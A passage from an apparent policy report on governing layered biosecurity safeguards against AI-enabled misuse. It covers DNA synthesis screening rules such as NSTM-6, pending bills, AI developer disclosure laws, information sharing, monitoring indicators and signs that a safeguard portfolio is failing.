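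The participants preferred several governance arrangements, each suited to a different part of the problem, to one body controlling everything. They suggested starting with a trade association for biotechnology companies. Dividing the work is sensible because the organisations in the table have different powers and answer to different people. But somebody should keep the map of routes, run the exercises and recalculate the remaining risk. A small office could do this without authority over any of the safeguards, provided that the organisations running them had to give it their test results.

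An industry body could do the job if no government will, but its members would be assessing themselves. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which regulated companies gain too much influence over the rules, among the main policy challenges for DNA screening.

### Sharing warning signs

In the five-safeguard example, sharing warning signs halved the risk from the skilled group, but only if every step in the process worked. The first step is to agree on what to report. An AI company might call a user suspicious after a month of odd questions, while a DNA supplier might apply the word to a customer after one order with an unexplained match. Organisations could use a shared form to record what they saw, how confident they are, how urgent the matter is and what they have already done. Without this information, the recipient can't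 rank the reports.

Both the companies that share information and the scientists it concerns also have to trust the recipient. A company may not want to tell a competitor which customers it has turned away, and a scientist may not want a private company to keep a file on them. A government office or an independent clearing house avoids some of this reluctance, though companies may hesitate to report to a foreign country's police.

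Companies will also need to check whether they can legally share information. Privacy law may restrict passing on a user's identity or conversations. Under competition law, suppliers that share information about a customer and then all refuse to serve them could look as if they had agreed on a boycott. Legislators could protect reports made in good faith to a named recipient for a stated purpose, and leave each supplier to decide for itself whether to serve the customer.

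Technology can reduce how much anyone needs to reveal. Participants at a Paris workshop run by RAND and NTI asked for privacy-preserving ways to share information (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025, *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*). SecureDNA's encrypted log, described earlier, is one such method for DNA orders.

The recipient needs enough staff to read the reports. SecureDNA would have denied 0.27 per cent of the DNA in its developers' test. If suppliers screened a million items a year at that rate and reported every denial, the recipient would get 2,700 reports. At three hours each, with 1,600 working hours per person per year, that is full-time work for five people. If suppliers were more cautious and reported 1 per cent of items, the recipient would need about 19 people. The recipient should also tell suppliers which reports were useful,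 because otherwise suppliers will have no way of improving their reports.

Existing arrangements cover parts of the chain. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium share a screening protocol. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the protocol is useful but depends on members keeping their word. Under a new US policy, described below, suppliers send warnings to the FBI, and a California law requires some AI developers to report serious safety incidents. Neither measure gets an AI company's warning about a user to the DNA supplier about to fill that user's order.

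Two pairs of bills announced in September 2026 might eventually help. One pair would direct the Department of Homeland Security to plan how to protect biotechnology as critical infrastructure. According to National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*, the plan would identify the industry's "Information Sharing and Analysis Organizations", through which companies exchange warnings. The bills are mainly about protecting biotechnology firms and genetic data from attackers, so someone would have to add misuse of the firms' own products to these organisations' discussions.

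### What the law compels

#### DNA screening in the United States

The US government first issued guidance on DNA screening in 2010, as a voluntary best practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how an executive order later made screening a condition of federal funding, and how another order, dated 5 May 2025, left its future uncertain. That order told agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework (ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

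The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, suppliers faced a deadline of 13 October 2026 for a stricter standard. It would require them to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if those sequences didn't resemble a listed hazard. Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance on how to comply had not appeared eleven days before the deadline.

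On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the new policy, known as NSTM-6. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must:

- screen orders of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified
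- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

A new benchtop machine must not run a job unless verified screening software has authorised it, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. This is close to the lock Baum and colleagues proposed. NIST will also send test orders to suppliers, which should show whether the suppliers act on their screening results.

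A researcher who breaks the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to check what their laboratories buy.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027 but leaves large gaps, because it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but NTI points out that nothing requires it to. The rule therefore applies directly to an insider at a federally funded university, but only indirectly to a lone novice ordering with their own money. A designer who treated NSTM-6 as complete screening coverage would overestimate its effect on the novice.

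Specialists welcomed the policy with reservations, according to a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but wasn't sure NIST would get the money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules for benchtop machines cover only new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but doesn't require them to.

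CSIS had already warned that proposed budget cuts threatened NIST and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main centre for testing AI models. NSTM-6 depends on NIST for its standards, its list of hazards and its tests, so any American portfolio now depends partly on NIST's budget. A future president could also change the policy without Congress.

#### The bills in Congress

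A law could cover every supplier. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which U.S. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced on 29 January, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write screening regulations. A summary by the bill tracker PolicyRisk lists audits of suppliers and civil penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations.

The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* describe screening as a "stopgap" while the government develops a comprehensive system. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains that the government would have to assess its existing biosecurity powers, plan how to close the gaps and start carrying out the plan. Of these measures, the bill comes closest to assigning responsibility for the whole set.

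A screening mandate has broad support. In June 2026, researchers, technologists and former White House officials signed an appeal for mandatory screening and record-keeping (GEN's *Open Letter*, 2026), and large DNA companies have endorsed a law covering the whole American market. These companies have a commercial interest in binding rivals that skip screening. That interest doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to let NIST, rather than the established suppliers, decide how demanding the tests should be.

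NTI wants Congress to merge the Senate bill with a similar House bill and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse and would have to be reintroduced. California is considering its own screening bill, AB 1864, but Gammack expects rules that vary by state to be hard to administer and easy for buyers to avoid.

#### Screening rules elsewhere

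Britain issued voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025 as part of a planned Biotech Act. Hopkins argues that American rules could also influence screening abroad, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them. The rules would have hardly any effect on foreign suppliers that sell only in their own countries.

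#### Laws on AI developers

Laws on AI developers mostly require them to disclose their plans and report problems. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires certain developers of advanced models to publish their safety frameworks, report specified critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two newer laws that set up a framework for independent audits and a state register of auditors. Auditors could check whether a company keeps its promises, but the company still makes most of the decisions about how strict its biology filter should be and who gets vetted access.

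New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice from July 2025 lists chemical and biological weapons among those risks. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

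The table applies these rules to the five safeguards of the earlier example, for a portfolio in the United States.

| Safeguard | What the law compels | What stays voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| A: hosted models | Published safety frameworks and incident reports, under state laws | The strictness of filters, monitoring and vetting |
| B: open-weight models and biological tools | The same disclosure, for the few developers large enough | Nearly everything else, including whether to release the weights |
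| C: synthesis screening | Certified suppliers for federally funded buyers, in full from October 2027 | Screening of private customers, and replacement of old benchtop machines |
| D: shared warning signs | Reports of flagged orders to federal authorities | Exchanges between AI companies and DNA suppliers |
| E: attribution and response | Record-keeping by certified suppliers | Most of the preparation, which depends on public budgets |

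Designers should give voluntary safeguards a wider range than compulsory ones, because companies can weaken the voluntary ones at short notice. The law barely covers B, so designers will have to rely mostly on money or persuasion there.

### Indicators and triggers

Every assumption behind the portfolio should have an indicator, a threshold level that triggers a new assessment, and a person who checks it. Participants at the Paris workshop recommended such "if–then" thresholds because they let people act even when nobody can quantify the overall risk. The levels below are illustrative.

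| Assumption | Indicator | If this happens | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models help attackers less than hosted ones | Scores of the best open-weight models on biology tests | One matches a hosted model that its developer placed under extra safeguards | Recalculate A and B, and bring forward spending on materials and response |
| Hosted models refuse novices' dangerous requests | A refusal test, repeated monthly | A model's score falls by ten points | Ask the developer why, and use the new score |
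| AI gives novices only modest help | Laboratory trials with current models | A trial finds that AI doubles the success rate | Recalculate every figure for the novice |
| Screening software recognises hazards | Tests that include new AI-designed sequences | A tool misses a hazard it should catch | Update the tool and screen stored orders again |
| Warnings lead to action | Harmless signals sent through the whole chain | More than one in ten gets lost | Repair the chain before adding safeguards to it |
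| Honest scientists can still work | Waiting times and refusals, by type of institution | Half of applicants wait more than two weeks | Simplify the vetting or hire more staff |

The fourth row uses the eight years of records that certified suppliers must keep. If an updated tool finds a hazard in an order from last year, investigators can still ask what the customer did with it.

Biological AI tools need a similar watch, and early alerts from RAND's planned observatory would be useful triggers for B.

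Small tests will set off many of these alarms by chance. Suppose the warning chain loses 5 per cent of signals, which is acceptable, and the assessor sends 20 test signals a month. If three or more lost signals set off the alarm, the chance of a false alarm in any month is about 7.5 per cent, and the chance of at least one in a year is about 61 per cent. The first response to a surprising result should usually be a larger test, started within days. A full reassessment can wait until that test confirms the result, unless delay would be dangerous.

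Published targets can also supply indicators, but they need to be read with an attacker in mind. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists four conditions that the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio would count as victory in 2030. More than 80 per cent of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines would screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of suppliers would correctly identify hazards in realistic tests. Legitimate customers would still get DNA cheaply and easily. Attackers wouldn't be able to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

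Suppose exactly 80 per cent of suppliers screen, and the 90 per cent applies to those that do. An attacker who picked a supplier at random would then face a working check 72 per cent of the time and succeed in the other 28 per cent of attempts. The secrecy condition matters a great deal because an attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen would always succeed. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the coverage. An assessor could solve this by showing the full list to the coordinating office and giving the public only the total.

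The assessor should start a new assessment after certain events without waiting for an indicator, including the release of a much more capable model, the theft of a hosted model's weights, a failed screening test at a major supplier, or a change in the law. The assessor doesn't have to redo everything. In the five-safeguard example, if an open-weight model makes B useless, the assessor only needs to recheck the figures that involve A or B.

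How often safeguards are reviewed also matters. NSTM-6 calls for a review at least every four years, and NTI wants the regulations under a new law reviewed every two years. Legislation can't keep up with models whose abilities and refusal rates change within months or even weeks, so laws should set the duty to screen or report and let a technical body update the tests. That body needs a permanent budget. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* similarly argues that someone has to fund updates to screening software, check that they work and ensure that suppliers install them.

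### Retiring a safeguard

Portfolios tend to grow because nobody wants to have removed a safeguard before an attack. But old safeguards use up money, staff time and researchers' patience. A workable rule is to retire a safeguard when no other safeguard depends on it and removing it would hardly change the remaining risk under any threat model, even with inputs at the end of their ranges that most favours keeping it.

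The test has to use the future portfolio as well as today's. For example, shared warning signs depend on synthesis screening. An assessor who tested them during a gap in the screening rules would find them worthless and might disband the team that works on them. Rebuilding that team when screening returned could take years.

The safest way to test whether a filter can be removed is to turn off its blocking in a test environment while it keeps recording what it would have blocked. The assessor then looks for attempts that only this filter would have caught. If there are none among 1,000 realistic test attempts, the share that only this filter would catch is probably below 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The money saved by removing the filter should go to a named replacement, because otherwise the removal only cuts the budget.

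The absence of attacks is a bad reason to retire anything, because a decade without one is likely even with poor safeguards.

### How failure shows

A portfolio can fail long before an attack, and the early signs are mostly administrative. If a team receives 300 alerts a week but can read only 250, after a year it will have a backlog of 2,600, and a new alert will wait more than ten weeks to be read. The time between an alert and a decision would reveal the problem within a month, while the number of alerts, which managers often report, would look normal throughout.

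Rules written by different offices may overload the people who do the checking. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects NSTM-6 to add a great deal of work for institutions' biosafety officers. A separate policy of July 2026 already requires institutions with federal life-science funding to assess all their proposed and continuing research for specified dangers, train researchers every year and appoint a responsible official (Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*). Each policy may be reasonable, but both may fail at the same time if the same few people have to carry them out.

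Vetted access can fail by keeping out honest researchers. A drop in applications might mean that the process works smoothly, or that scientists at small institutions have given up and moved to an open-weight model. The operator should therefore compare approval rates for large and small institutions and for different countries, and ask people who abandoned an application what they used instead.

Dependence on one vendor or list is harder to see, since every layer may pass its own test. CSIS counted 63 items on the main US list of regulated agents and toxins, and about 150 once it added export controls. Under NSTM-6, NIST will maintain both the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm for identifying them. This should raise the standard of the weakest suppliers, but every supplier could then miss whatever NIST omits. Hopkins recommends expanding the industry of independent screening companies,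 which would protect against one vendor going out of business but not against a gap in a list they all use. Testers should therefore include some hazards that aren't on the shared list, and customer checks should never be waived just because a sequence has passed.

Discovery by luck is perhaps the clearest sign that safeguards are weaker than the assessment estimated. Homeland Security Newswire notes that unlicensed biological laboratories in the United States have operated until someone found them by accident. For each incident or near miss, the coordinating office should record who found it and which safeguard should have caught it. If most discoveries come from chance or journalists, the assessment's pass rates are probably too low.
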